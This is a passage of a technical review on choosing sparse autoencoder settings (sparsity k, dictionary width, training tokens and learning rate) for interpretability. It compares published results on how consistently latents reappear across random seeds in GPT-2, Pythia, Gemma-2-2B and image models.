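| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 | 80 |

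In three of the four sweeps, the lowest value tested gave the highest agreement, so those sweeps don't show where agreement peaks. Only the Gemma-2-2B sweep has lower scores on both sides of its best value, and because each k is double the one before, the peak could be anywhere between 40 and 160. Each score on that model comes from a single pair of runs, and Song and colleagues don't report how much lower agreement was at a k of 40 or 160.

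Their sweeps over L1 penalties give some further evidence that very strong sparsity can hurt. Gated SAEs on both models and ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B did best at a penalty below the strongest one tested. However, the cause could be dead latents rather than merged features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrived at a higher L0 for Gemma-2-2B using sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can recognise labelled concepts from a few latents. On layer 12, the layer that Song and colleagues used, BatchTopK SAEs did best at an L0 of around 200, whereas Song and colleagues found them most consistent at 80.

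Merging could explain this gap, since SAEs trained at k = 80 with different seeds may agree well partly because they all merge the same features. But probing is an imperfect measure of whether features are correct, and neither study measured both probing performance and agreement on the same SAEs.

### Should k err on the high side?

Song and colleagues advise researchers who don't know the true sparsity to set the target slightly high, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times the true value. On GPT-2, increases of this size reduced agreement. Raising k from 32 to 48 (1.5 times) lowered the stable share by 5.9 points, and raising it from 64 to 80 (1.25 times) lowered it by 2.3 points. Judged by agreement alone, the smaller k was better in both comparisons, contrary to the advice.

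The advice is still reasonable for anyone who needs individual features to be correct. It is worth losing a few points of agreement to avoid latents that merge several features, especially in steering, where adding a merged latent's direction would push the model towards all of them at once. TopK also needs some slack in k because it uses the same k on every token, while the number of active features varies. The synthetic test couldn't show this benefit because every data point had exactly 8 features.

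The factor itself deserves less trust, because it comes from one small synthetic setting and nobody knows the true sparsity of a language model's activations. If the true sparsity were 200 for Gemma-2-2B, following the advice would mean using a k between 240 and 300, at least three times the most consistent value.

### Choosing a range and reading the curve

A reasonable first sweep starts with k at about 1% of the activation dimension and doubles it until it reaches roughly a sixth of the dimension. For a model with 768 dimensions, the values are 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. This range extends below the lowest values in the published sweeps and stays well below the collapse at half the dimension. If the best score falls at either end of the range, the optimum may lie outside it, and the sweep needs another value beyond that end.

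Agreement alone can't reveal whether k is too small, so the sweep needs a second measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors within one SAE:

c_dec = (2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where n is the number of latents and the sum covers every pair i < j. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, they point in more similar directions and c_dec rises. In their synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B it jumped when L0 fell much below 200, and probing worked best just before the jump.

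The measure needs only one run per k, but on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. It is therefore better at ruling out a k that is far too small than at finding the exact optimum. The paper that proposed it recommends using it alongside probing where labelled data exists.

Together with the number of live latents, these measures help to interpret the curve:

| As k changes | Likely explanation | Next step |
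|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises as k falls, and c_dec stays flat | The smaller k leaves less room for seeds to differ | Keep lowering k while reconstruction remains acceptable |
| Agreement rises as k falls, but c_dec jumps | Runs are merging the same features | Return to the smallest k before the jump |
| Agreement falls as k rises, and many latents die | Dead latents account for part of the fall | Recalculate agreement on live latents and report how many there are |
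| Agreement falls on both sides of one value | The sweep has bracketed the peak | Try values in between, with more seeds |

If agreement peaks at a k where c_dec has already jumped, it is safer to use the most consistent k above the jump. A researcher who only wants a reproducible summary of the activations could use the smaller k, but shouldn't treat its latents as separate features.

For ReLU and JumpReLU, the horizontal axis should show the measured L0, not the penalty. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, a wide range of JumpReLU penalties gave almost the same L0, close to the true L0. Evenly spaced penalties can therefore produce several nearly identical SAEs and leave large gaps in L0 elsewhere.

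If k changes during training, it should start high and decrease. In synthetic data with a true L0 of 11, BatchTopK SAEs learned the correct features when k started at 20 and gradually decreased to 11. When k started at 2 and gradually increased to 11, the SAEs still had many incorrect latents at the end of training.

The sweep also has to use SAEs as wide as the final one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 synthetic features, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, so a k chosen on a narrow SAE may be too low for a wider one.

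## Choosing the dictionary width

Widening a dictionary usually lowers the share of its latents that reappear when the SAE is retrained with another seed, but raises the number that do. A wide SAE can therefore score worse on consistency than a narrow one and still contain several times as many reproducible latents. The size of the drop depends on the model, the layer and the sparsity, and on some layers the share rises instead.

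### How far the shared fraction falls

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs of several widths on the output of a feedforward layer (MLP) in Pythia-160M, and the shared fraction fell as the width grew. They plot the curve but state only one value, 42% at 32,768 latents. Their 30% comes from an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, so the two results come from different models and training text as well as different widths.

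They say that all their SAEs have an expansion factor (the number of latents per activation dimension) of 36, but the sizes they report imply about 43 for Pythia-160M and 32 for Llama. Llama's SAE had the lower shared fraction despite its lower expansion factor, so the expansion factor alone doesn't predict agreement across models.

An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, describes the same experiment on Pythia-160M but reports that 53% of latents are shared at a width of 32,768, compared with 42% in the later, published paper. The paper also requires a latent's encoder and decoder matchings to agree, but this can't explain the gap, because both versions use the same threshold, which according to the post already excludes over 99% of latents whose matchings disagree. Both texts give the same average similarities for latents whose matchings agree and for those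 whose matchings disagree, which suggests that they describe the same SAEs. Neither text explains the discrepancy. A gap of 11 points is a reason not to read much into small differences between widths.

The post also gives a rough figure for a much wider SAE on Pythia-160M, with 131,072 latents. More than 30% of the latents had different partners in the encoder and decoder matchings, so fewer than 70% can count as shared. The researchers stopped at this width because the matching took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

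*Beyond SAEs* reports exact values for smaller widths on the same model, but for the residual stream and using average cosine similarity instead of the fraction of shared latents. At an L0 of 32, TopK scored 0.84 with 3,072 latents, 0.81 with 6,144 and 0.78 with 12,288.

### The share can fall while the number rises

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the broadest sweep, with TopK SAEs of three widths on three layers of three models.

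| Model | Layer | Stable share at 16,384 / 32,768 / 65,536 latents | Unstable share at the same widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9% / 35.6% / 38.7% | 21.9% / 16.1% / 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% / 44.0% / 43.2% | 8.0% / 6.6% / 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4% / 47.0% / 43.3% | 3.1% / 3.5% / 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1% / 55.8% / 63.4% | 13.6% / 10.9% / 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3% / 56.9% / 31.6% | 6.2% / 9.6% / 46.8% |
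| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46.1% / 52.7% / 45.6% | 6.4% / 7.7% / 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 65.3% / 64.7% / 58.8% | 4.2% / 2.7% / 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 56.3% / 54.8% / 48.2% | 1.3% / 1.2% / 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 68.1% / 62.9% / 50.9% | 0.5% / 0.8% / 2.0% |

The stable share falls as the dictionary gets wider on every layer of Gemma-2-2B, by as much as 17 points on layer 18. On GPT-2 it changes little, rising in some cases and falling in others. On layer 4 of Pythia-160M, it rises by 21 points.

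The widest SAEs on layer 7 of Pythia-160M look like a training failure. Their share of unstable latents jumps to 46.8%, or about 30,700 latents, while neighbouring layers show no similar jump. Many dead latents would produce this result, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't report how many there were. Counting the live latents would help show whether such a jump in a width sweep comes from dead latents or from the width itself.

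The widest SAE had the most stable latents in all nine rows. On layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the number tripled from about 11,200 to 33,400, although the share of latents that were stable fell. Even on the problematic layer of Pythia-160M, the number more than doubled. A researcher who wants as many reproducible latents as possible would therefore choose the widest SAE, while one who will pick latents without checking them against another run should care more about the share.

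Widening the dictionary doesn't always add many reproducible latents. *Beyond SAEs* counted the latents whose average similarity to their matches in the other runs was above 0.7. For most of the ordinary SAEs, this count grew slowly or levelled off as the dictionary widened, particularly on image models.

### Differences between models and layers

The layer can matter more than the width. On GPT-2, the stable share at 16,384 latents is 14.5 points higher on layer 10 than on layer 4, while quadrupling the width changes it by at most about 5 points on any layer. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 21 SAEs on each layer of GPT-2 and found that the stable share increased with depth.

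This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant agreement across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and less in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs trained on MLP outputs agreed more across seeds than SAEs trained on the residual stream, but not on Pythia.

Paulo and Belrose also report that smaller models tend to have higher shared fractions. The table above shows the opposite at 16,384 latents, where every tested layer of Gemma-2-2B has a higher stable share than any tested layer of the two smaller models. Part of this difference could come from Gemma's lower expansion factor, since its activations have 2,304 dimensions and the smaller models' have 768. But Gemma's SAEs with 65,536 latents have a higher expansion factor than the smaller models' SAEs with 16,384 (28 against 21), and their average stable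 share is still higher, at 53% compared with 42% for GPT-2 and 47% for Pythia-160M.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* kept the expansion factor at 16 and k at 64 across four models. The share of stable features was 64% on Pythia-70M, 67% on Pythia-160M, 56% on Pythia-410M and 57% on GPT-2. The SAEs for the first two models were trained on a billion tokens and those for the other two on 500 million, so the comparison doesn't show a clear effect of model size.

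Llama's low score is therefore not necessarily due to the model's size. Training a narrower SAE on the same Llama layer and data would show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from the dictionary width.

### How width and sparsity interact

*Beyond SAEs* varied width and L0 together on two image models and two language models. The table gives the average decoder cosine for TopK at widths of 4, 8 and 16 times the activation dimension.

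| Latents | L0 | DINOv2 | CLIP | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 6,144 | 128 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
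| 12,288 | 128 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

At an L0 of 32, quadrupling the width lowers the score by 0.40 on DINOv2 but by only 0.03 on GPT-2. Reconstruction doesn't visibly improve on DINOv2, where the explained variance is 96% at both widths, but on GPT-2 the explained variance rises from 89% to 92%.

On image models, width also changes which L0 gives the most consistency across seeds. On both image models, an L0 of 32 is best with 3,072 latents, but 64 is best at the two larger widths. With 12,288 latents, 128 is also better than 32. This is another reason to choose k at the final width, at least for image models. On the language models, an L0 of 32 is best at every width.

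One likely reason is that latents in a wide, very sparse SAE have few examples to learn from. The average latent is active on L0/width of the tokens, which at an L0 of 32 is about 1% with 3,072 latents and 0.26% with 12,288. In the 12,288-latent SAEs on DINOv2 with an L0 of 32, an average of 1,300 latents were dead, though the number varied widely between seeds. If dead latents match about as well as random vectors, leaving them out would raise the score from 0.50 to about 0.55, still below the 0.60 at an L0 of 64. The same pattern appeared on CLIP, where no latents died.

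Having fewer examples per latent doesn't fully explain the effect of width. Quadrupling both the width and L0 keeps the average latent active on 1% of tokens, but the score on DINOv2 still falls from 0.90 to 0.58. Raising L0 from 32 to 128 without widening the SAE lowers the score by only 0.08, so most of that drop seems to come from the extra latents. On GPT-2, quadrupling both lowers the score by 0.14, and raising L0 alone lowers it by 0.12.

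The image SAEs also had far fewer weight updates. Each batch contained 128 whole images, so one pass over the 1.28 million images gave about 10,000 updates, compared with about 122,000 for the language SAEs. Wide SAEs may need more updates to converge, so short training may explain part of the steep fall on images. The experiments can't separate this effect from that of differences between image and text activations.

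The effect of width also depends on the architecture:

- The ReLU SAE on GPT-2 that scored 0.42 after losing most of its latents had 12,288 of them. At the same L0 of about 32, ReLU scored 0.91 with 3,072 latents, of which 6 were dead, and 0.79 with 6,144, of which 845 were dead. At an L0 of about 128, where few latents died, quadrupling the width lowered the score only from 0.87 to 0.84.
- On DINOv2 at an L0 of about 64, quadrupling the width cost ConSDL 0.10 and TopK 0.29.

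### Width and tokens per latent

The main width sweeps trained wide and narrow SAEs on the same number of tokens, so the wide ones had less data per latent. In their sweep, Gerasimov and colleagues usually trained on a billion tokens, so quadrupling the width cut the tokens per latent from about 61,000 to 15,000. Some of the decline in consistency they attribute to width could therefore be due to having fewer tokens per latent.

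Training on more tokens doesn't remove the disagreement between seeds. EleutherAI trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens, or about 61,000 tokens per latent. More than 30% of its latents still had no consistent partner across seeds. An experiment would have to increase the number of tokens in proportion to the number of latents to isolate the effect of width.

### Spare latents and missing latents

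With synthetic data, researchers can see what happens when a dictionary is too wide or too narrow for the features in the data. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with five seeds on 50,000 data points, each combining 8 features.

| Latents | True features | Match with the true features (GT-MCC) | Match between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

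With twice as many latents as features, each run recovers the features well, but the runs agree less. As with a large k, Song and colleagues attribute this to runs settling on different versions of the same feature. With a tenth as many latents as features, an SAE can't represent them all, so both scores are low. The two cases use different sets of true features, so the table doesn't show what happens as one dictionary grows.

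GT-MCC (0.95) is higher than PW-MCC (0.77) partly because it matches each of the 80 features with one latent and ignores the other 80 latents, while PW-MCC includes all 160. If the errors in different runs were unrelated, the latents that represent true features would agree across runs at about 0.95², or 0.90. The spare latents would then have to average 0.64 to give an overall PW-MCC of 0.77. So an SAE can contain an accurate and reproducible dictionary alongside many spare latents that lower its PW-MCC.

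In *Beyond SAEs*, near-copies make up less than 2% of the dictionary even in the widest TopK SAEs on GPT-2, so spare latents in real SAEs may instead split broad features into narrower ones. EleutherAI suggests that different seeds can split features differently and still reach a similar loss. In one example from *Beyond SAEs*, a ConSDL latent for golden retrievers in a narrow CLIP dictionary corresponded to six latents in a wider one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. But the TopK SAEs had almost the same retriever latent at both widths, so adding latents does not always split a feature.

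### Both problems in one dictionary

A dictionary can have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones. To imitate the uneven frequencies of concepts in language, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten clusters of 80 and chose cluster i with probability proportional to 1/i. They drew the features of each data point from a single cluster.

They then counted how many of the SAE's latents matched features in each cluster. The number was roughly

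Dᵢ ≈ n · pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

where n is the width, pᵢ is the probability of cluster i and β is about 1.34. Because β is greater than 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share. A cluster that is ten times as common as another gets about 22 times as many latents.

The next table shows the formula's results for Song and colleagues' 80-latent SAE and for a hypothetical 400-latent one, assuming β stays the same.

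| Cluster | Share of the data | Latents per feature, width 80 | Latents per feature, width 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With 80 latents, even the most common cluster has too few. With 400, the dictionary has only half as many latents as there are features, but the most common cluster still has about as many latents per feature as the redundant case above. The rarest cluster has about as few as the compressive case.

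Widening a dictionary could then raise agreement on rare features, which get latents of their own, while lowering it on common ones. The overall effect would depend on how many rare and common features a layer has. This may be why the stable share rises with width on layer 4 of GPT-2 and falls on layer 10, though nobody has measured the distribution of features on those layers.

### Do frequent latents agree more?

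If rare features have too few latents, latents that rarely fire should agree less between runs. Song and colleagues found this pattern in a larger synthetic test with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, and again in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The last column below, calculated from their averages, shows how much each group contributes to the total distance from perfect agreement.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine | Share of the total shortfall |
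|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 2% |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 24% |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 59% |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 14% |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | less than 0.1% |

The rarest latents are the least consistent across seeds, but there are so few of them that most of the disagreement comes from latents with ordinary frequencies. Removing the rarest latents from this SAE would therefore barely improve its overall consistency score.

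Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship. In their SAEs on Pythia-160M, the most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the least frequent had none. Between these extremes, many latents without a counterpart fired more often than latents found in every run. EleutherAI takes this as evidence that different seeds split or absorb common features differently, but spare latents for common features would produce the same pattern. The two studies also used different widths and parts of the model. Song and colleagues averaged over wide frequency ranges, which can hide a group of frequent but unmatched latents.

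Frequency only weakly predicts whether an individual latent is stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* measured how well frequency separates stable latents from unstable ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2, where 0.5 is chance. The test included only live latents, so it left out the frequency range where Song and colleagues found the lowest agreement. Frequency may therefore help to identify very rare, unreliable latents but be of little use for the rest.

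The kind of text a latent responds to is a better guide to its stability. Gerasimov and colleagues generated explanations for latents on GPT-2 and found that the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy. A latent that fires on words containing "wr" is therefore a riskier choice than one that fires on expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

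### Crowded latents are more stable

The best single predictor of feature stability in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) is a latent's crowding score, the average cosine between its decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M at k = 64, the score had an AUROC of 0.82, and latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones.

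The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that each run would have more freedom to arrange its latents in a crowded region, whereas every run would have to find an isolated direction. The idea that spare latents cause disagreement leads to the same expectation. That idea may be reconciled with the result if crowded latents in these SAEs are related but distinct, since the study found almost no near-duplicates. The researchers suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents, while isolated latents may be accidents of initialization.

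A crowded latent might also pass the 0.7 threshold simply because the other run has many vectors nearby. Two checks make this unlikely:

- The researchers rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which kept its internal geometry but destroyed any correspondence between the runs. No latent then passed the threshold. When they instead labelled the closest matches as stable, crowding predicted those labels no better than chance.
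- They compared the activations of matched latents. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the matched latents were responding to the same tokens. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary.

These results compare latents within one dictionary. They don't imply that a wider, more crowded dictionary will be more stable overall.

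Crowding is useful when training a second SAE, or matching two very wide dictionaries, would take too much compute. Combined with five other statistics from a single run, including average activation strength and contribution to reconstruction, it reached an AUROC of 0.87. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.82 on Pythia-410M, almost as well as one trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads, but 0.41, worse than chance, without rescaling. All of these SAEs used TopK and had 16 times as many latents as dimensions, so researchers using a different architecture or expansion factor should check the ranking against a second seed before relying on it.

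## Setting the learning rate and the number of training tokens

The dictionary of an SAE keeps changing long after its reconstruction error has levelled off, so training past that point can still make seeds agree much more. But in the longest published sweep, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. There is much less evidence on the learning rate, because none of the main studies varied it and measured agreement between seeds.

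### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary

The gap between when the loss levels off and when the dictionaries do is widest for the small transformer that Liu studied, which does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss of its TopK SAEs levelled off by epoch 20 (20 passes over the data). At that point, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then climbed for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at the 0.73 given earlier.

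That ratio may not apply to language models. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, so the SAE trains on the same inputs many times, whereas SAEs on language models usually train on each activation once.

The order of events seems to carry over, since Liu found the same delay on Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, Liu also varied the width from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions they effectively use). An apparent threshold in this ratio between stable and unstable SAEs disappeared with enough training, and agreement at every width reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline. This supports the earlier suspicion that undertraining explains part of the fall in agreement in other width sweeps.

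For dictionaries of this size in 1,024 dimensions, the random baseline is only about 0.1 to 0.13, so 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline is an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Even after long training, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run was below the usual threshold of 0.7.

The workshop paper *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay in SAEs trained with little compute on stored activations. It gives the same 1.5% figure as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two papers probably describe the same experiments and should count as one piece of evidence.

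Ghosh and colleagues measured the delay on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. In the table, a latent has a consistent counterpart if the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same partner for it. It is shared if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities with that partner also both exceed 0.7.

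| SAE | Tokens | Latents with a consistent counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's, but only 17% of the BatchTopK latents were close enough to their final directions to count as shared. Other standard tests were no better at revealing this difference. Scores for finding a labelled concept in a single latent hardly depended on the number of tokens, and scores for automatic explanations sometimes fell with more tokens.

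These figures measure how far a dictionary still has to move, not how well two seeds agree. The runs may even have shared a seed. In two of the three example pairs of ReLU latents that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would almost never happen with thousands of latents and independent starting weights. Shared starting weights would raise the match, so SAEs trained from different seeds for 50 million tokens might agree less than the table suggests.

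It is also unclear how the short runs differed from the longer ones. The paper reports that the number of optimisation steps was the same for every training budget and that each activation was used only once. Both can be true only if the runs with less data used smaller batches.

### Agreement rises with training in the larger studies

Token counts alone are a poor way to compare training length across studies, because batch sizes differ by a factor of 32. The last column below is the number of tokens divided by the batch size.

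| Study | Model | Tokens | Tokens per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 500 million | 2,048 | 244,000 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 8 billion | 65,568 | 122,000 |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M | 1 billion | 32,768 | 31,000 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, main setting | GPT-2 | 1 billion | 8,192 | 122,000 |
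| Gerasimov and colleagues, longest runs | GPT-2 | 10 billion | 8,192 | 1.2 million |

Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on a sixteenth as many tokens as Paulo and Belrose did, but with twice as many updates. The extra updates and the smaller width of these SAEs may partly explain why they agreed more across seeds. No study has varied the batch size to test whether tokens or updates matter more for agreement.

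Song and colleagues trained seven SAE architectures on Pythia-160M, and PW-MCC rose steadily during training for all of them. BatchTopK started out less consistent than Gated SAEs but overtook them, and its PW-MCC was still rising at 500 million tokens. The ranking of architectures therefore depends partly on when training stops, and a comparison at a small token budget could favour those that converge fastest.

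Paulo and Belrose also found that the shared fraction on Pythia-160M rose with training time, although they show this only in a plot. They use the trend as a second argument that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement improves.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds, at six checkpoints between 50 million and a billion tokens. For k = 64 and k = 128, the share of stable latents rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. At k = 64, excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, 15% were stable (matched in both) at 50 million tokens and 76% at a billion.

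Longer training doesn't always make SAEs more consistent, at least on synthetic data. In Song and colleagues' 16-feature test, agreement between ReLU SAEs peaked and then fell, and so did their match with the true features. The ReLU curve on Pythia-160M showed no similar decline, so the decline in the synthetic test may be due to its negative coefficients.

### Where longer training stops helping

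Gerasimov and colleagues ran the longest sweep, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on GPT-2. They trained a separate set of SAEs for each token count. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off near 8%, or about 1,300 latents. The stable share kept rising up to 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

Most of the benefit to the unstable latents probably came within the first billion tokens. Training on ten times as much data brought an improvement no larger than the gap between the study's two earlier figures for a billion tokens, 9.8% and 8.0%.

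Since the unstable share stayed flat while the stable share rose, the late gains must have come from latents between the two categories. These made up about 38% of the dictionary at a billion tokens in the architecture comparison. Extra training is therefore more useful for getting latents that reappear in nearly every run than for eliminating those that never reappear.

The 8% figure comes from one layer, one width and one k. ReLU SAEs on the same layer had an unstable share of 0.3% to 0.6% after a billion tokens, so a plateau at 8% isn't a general property of SAEs.

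### Why some latents never settle

Gerasimov and colleagues trace the remaining instability to the region of activation space that unstable latents share. Every run recovers this region but divides it differently. If two divisions reconstruct the data equally well, further training does not push either run toward the other's division.

To test this, they first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy. They put the decoder vectors into a matrix, calculated its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … (which measure how far the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions) and computed the effective rank:

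ER = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line, and it equals the full dimension if they are spread equally in every direction. In samples of equal size, it was about 500 out of a possible 768 for unstable latents and about 620 for stable ones.

They then checked whether different runs use the same region. They took the r main directions of the unstable latents in run a and calculated how much of the unstable latents in run s those directions capture:

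‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

Here Xₛ holds the decoder vectors of run s, and Pₐ projects them onto the directions from run a. The result was close to the one from projecting onto run s's own directions.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the region is large. Any 500 of the 768 dimensions would capture about 65% of the squared length of a random vector. In a more convincing test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to pick out a run's unstable latents from their decoder vectors alone, and it worked almost as well on a different run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its picks that are correct, was between 0.67 and 0.73. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in different places from other latents, and in much the same places in every run.

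### What the synthetic test shows

In their earlier synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 features to a plane to check whether a shared region can cause instability by itself. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, while the others reappeared in nearly every run. Other values of k and other dimensions for the shared region gave the same split.

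The 0.25 is surprisingly low if the runs were only rotating their latents within the plane. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees on either side, so four evenly spaced latents are enough to cover every direction in a plane. If each run had spread 20 latents around the plane, almost every latent would have had a match in every other run. So either many of the latents must point partly out of the plane, or the runs must have placed very few latents in it. The test shows that features confined to a small region are hard to recover consistently, but it doesn't show that rotation within the region is the only cause.

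The true features were still detectable in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected the data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, and for each they computed

x − x̂ + g

where x̂ is the reconstruction and g is the unstable latent's contribution to it. If the SAE has represented the other features correctly, what remains is one true feature from the plane. Grouping these remainders into 20 clusters gave directions much closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents were. So the SAE had failed to find features that the data did identify, which is different from the data allowing several equally good answers. The method can't repair a real SAE, because it requires knowing how many features there are. Retraining the encoder around the corrected directions didn't improve reconstruction either.

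Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The synthetic region also holds ten features per dimension, while GPT-2 has about three unstable latents per effective dimension.

The activation check in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* doesn't show whether the shared-region explanation is correct, because the explanation is about latents that have no match in another run, and the check covers only latents that do.

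The loss may also contribute to the instability. Directions in which the activations vary little add little to the squared error, so training does little to correct errors in them. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that gives these directions more weight. It could reduce the unstable share, but it made reconstruction substantially worse.

They also built an SAE from latents that had reappeared in at least about 30% of the other runs, then trained it for about 2 million more tokens. Some of its latents moved to directions that reappeared less often. Reconstruction can therefore benefit from directions that other runs don't find. This is another reason not to expect more training to reduce the unstable share to zero.

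### How little is known about the learning rate

Song et al. and *Beyond SAEs* used a learning rate of 0.0003 on language models, while *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used 0.001. None of them reports how agreement across seeds changes when only the learning rate changes.

The last two studies both trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents and k = 64 on Pythia-160M. The average cosine between seeds was 0.80 at the higher learning rate, 0.001, and 0.71 at the lower one. This is rough evidence that 0.001 isn't too high for runs to agree. It doesn't show that a higher rate is better, because the run at the higher rate also had twice as many tokens, a fixed data order, a different layer and a more lenient matching rule.

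*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) sweeps learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, though for an unusual SAE without a decoder. It uses two optimisers, Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with three seeds per setting. When the SAE was trained with SGD, a simple classifier trained on its latents was 92–94% accurate at every learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, Adam reached nearly 50% lower loss than SGD without producing better features. The experiment measured the accuracy of each run but not whether different seeds learned the same latents. Two quite different dictionaries can support equally accurate classifiers, so similar accuracy does not show that the seeds were consistent.

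A good sweep of learning rates would also have to vary the training length. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each update, so at a low rate the latents may not have time to move far from their random starting directions. If the number of tokens is fixed, a low rate could then look inconsistent across seeds when it only needs longer training. Training at each rate for two different lengths would help to separate the effect of the rate itself from the effect of too little training.

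Until someone runs that experiment, a learning rate of 0.0003 is a reasonable default because two studies that used it found high agreement. This shows only that the rate can work, and a different one might do better.

The effect of learning-rate decay, which lowers the rate towards the end of training, is also untested. Song and colleagues began the decay after 80% of the updates, at about 400 million tokens. Smaller steps should let latents settle into their final directions instead of jittering around them, which could raise agreement between seeds. But they did not train a comparison run without decay, so the last part of their training curve can't separate the effect of decay from that of extra tokens.

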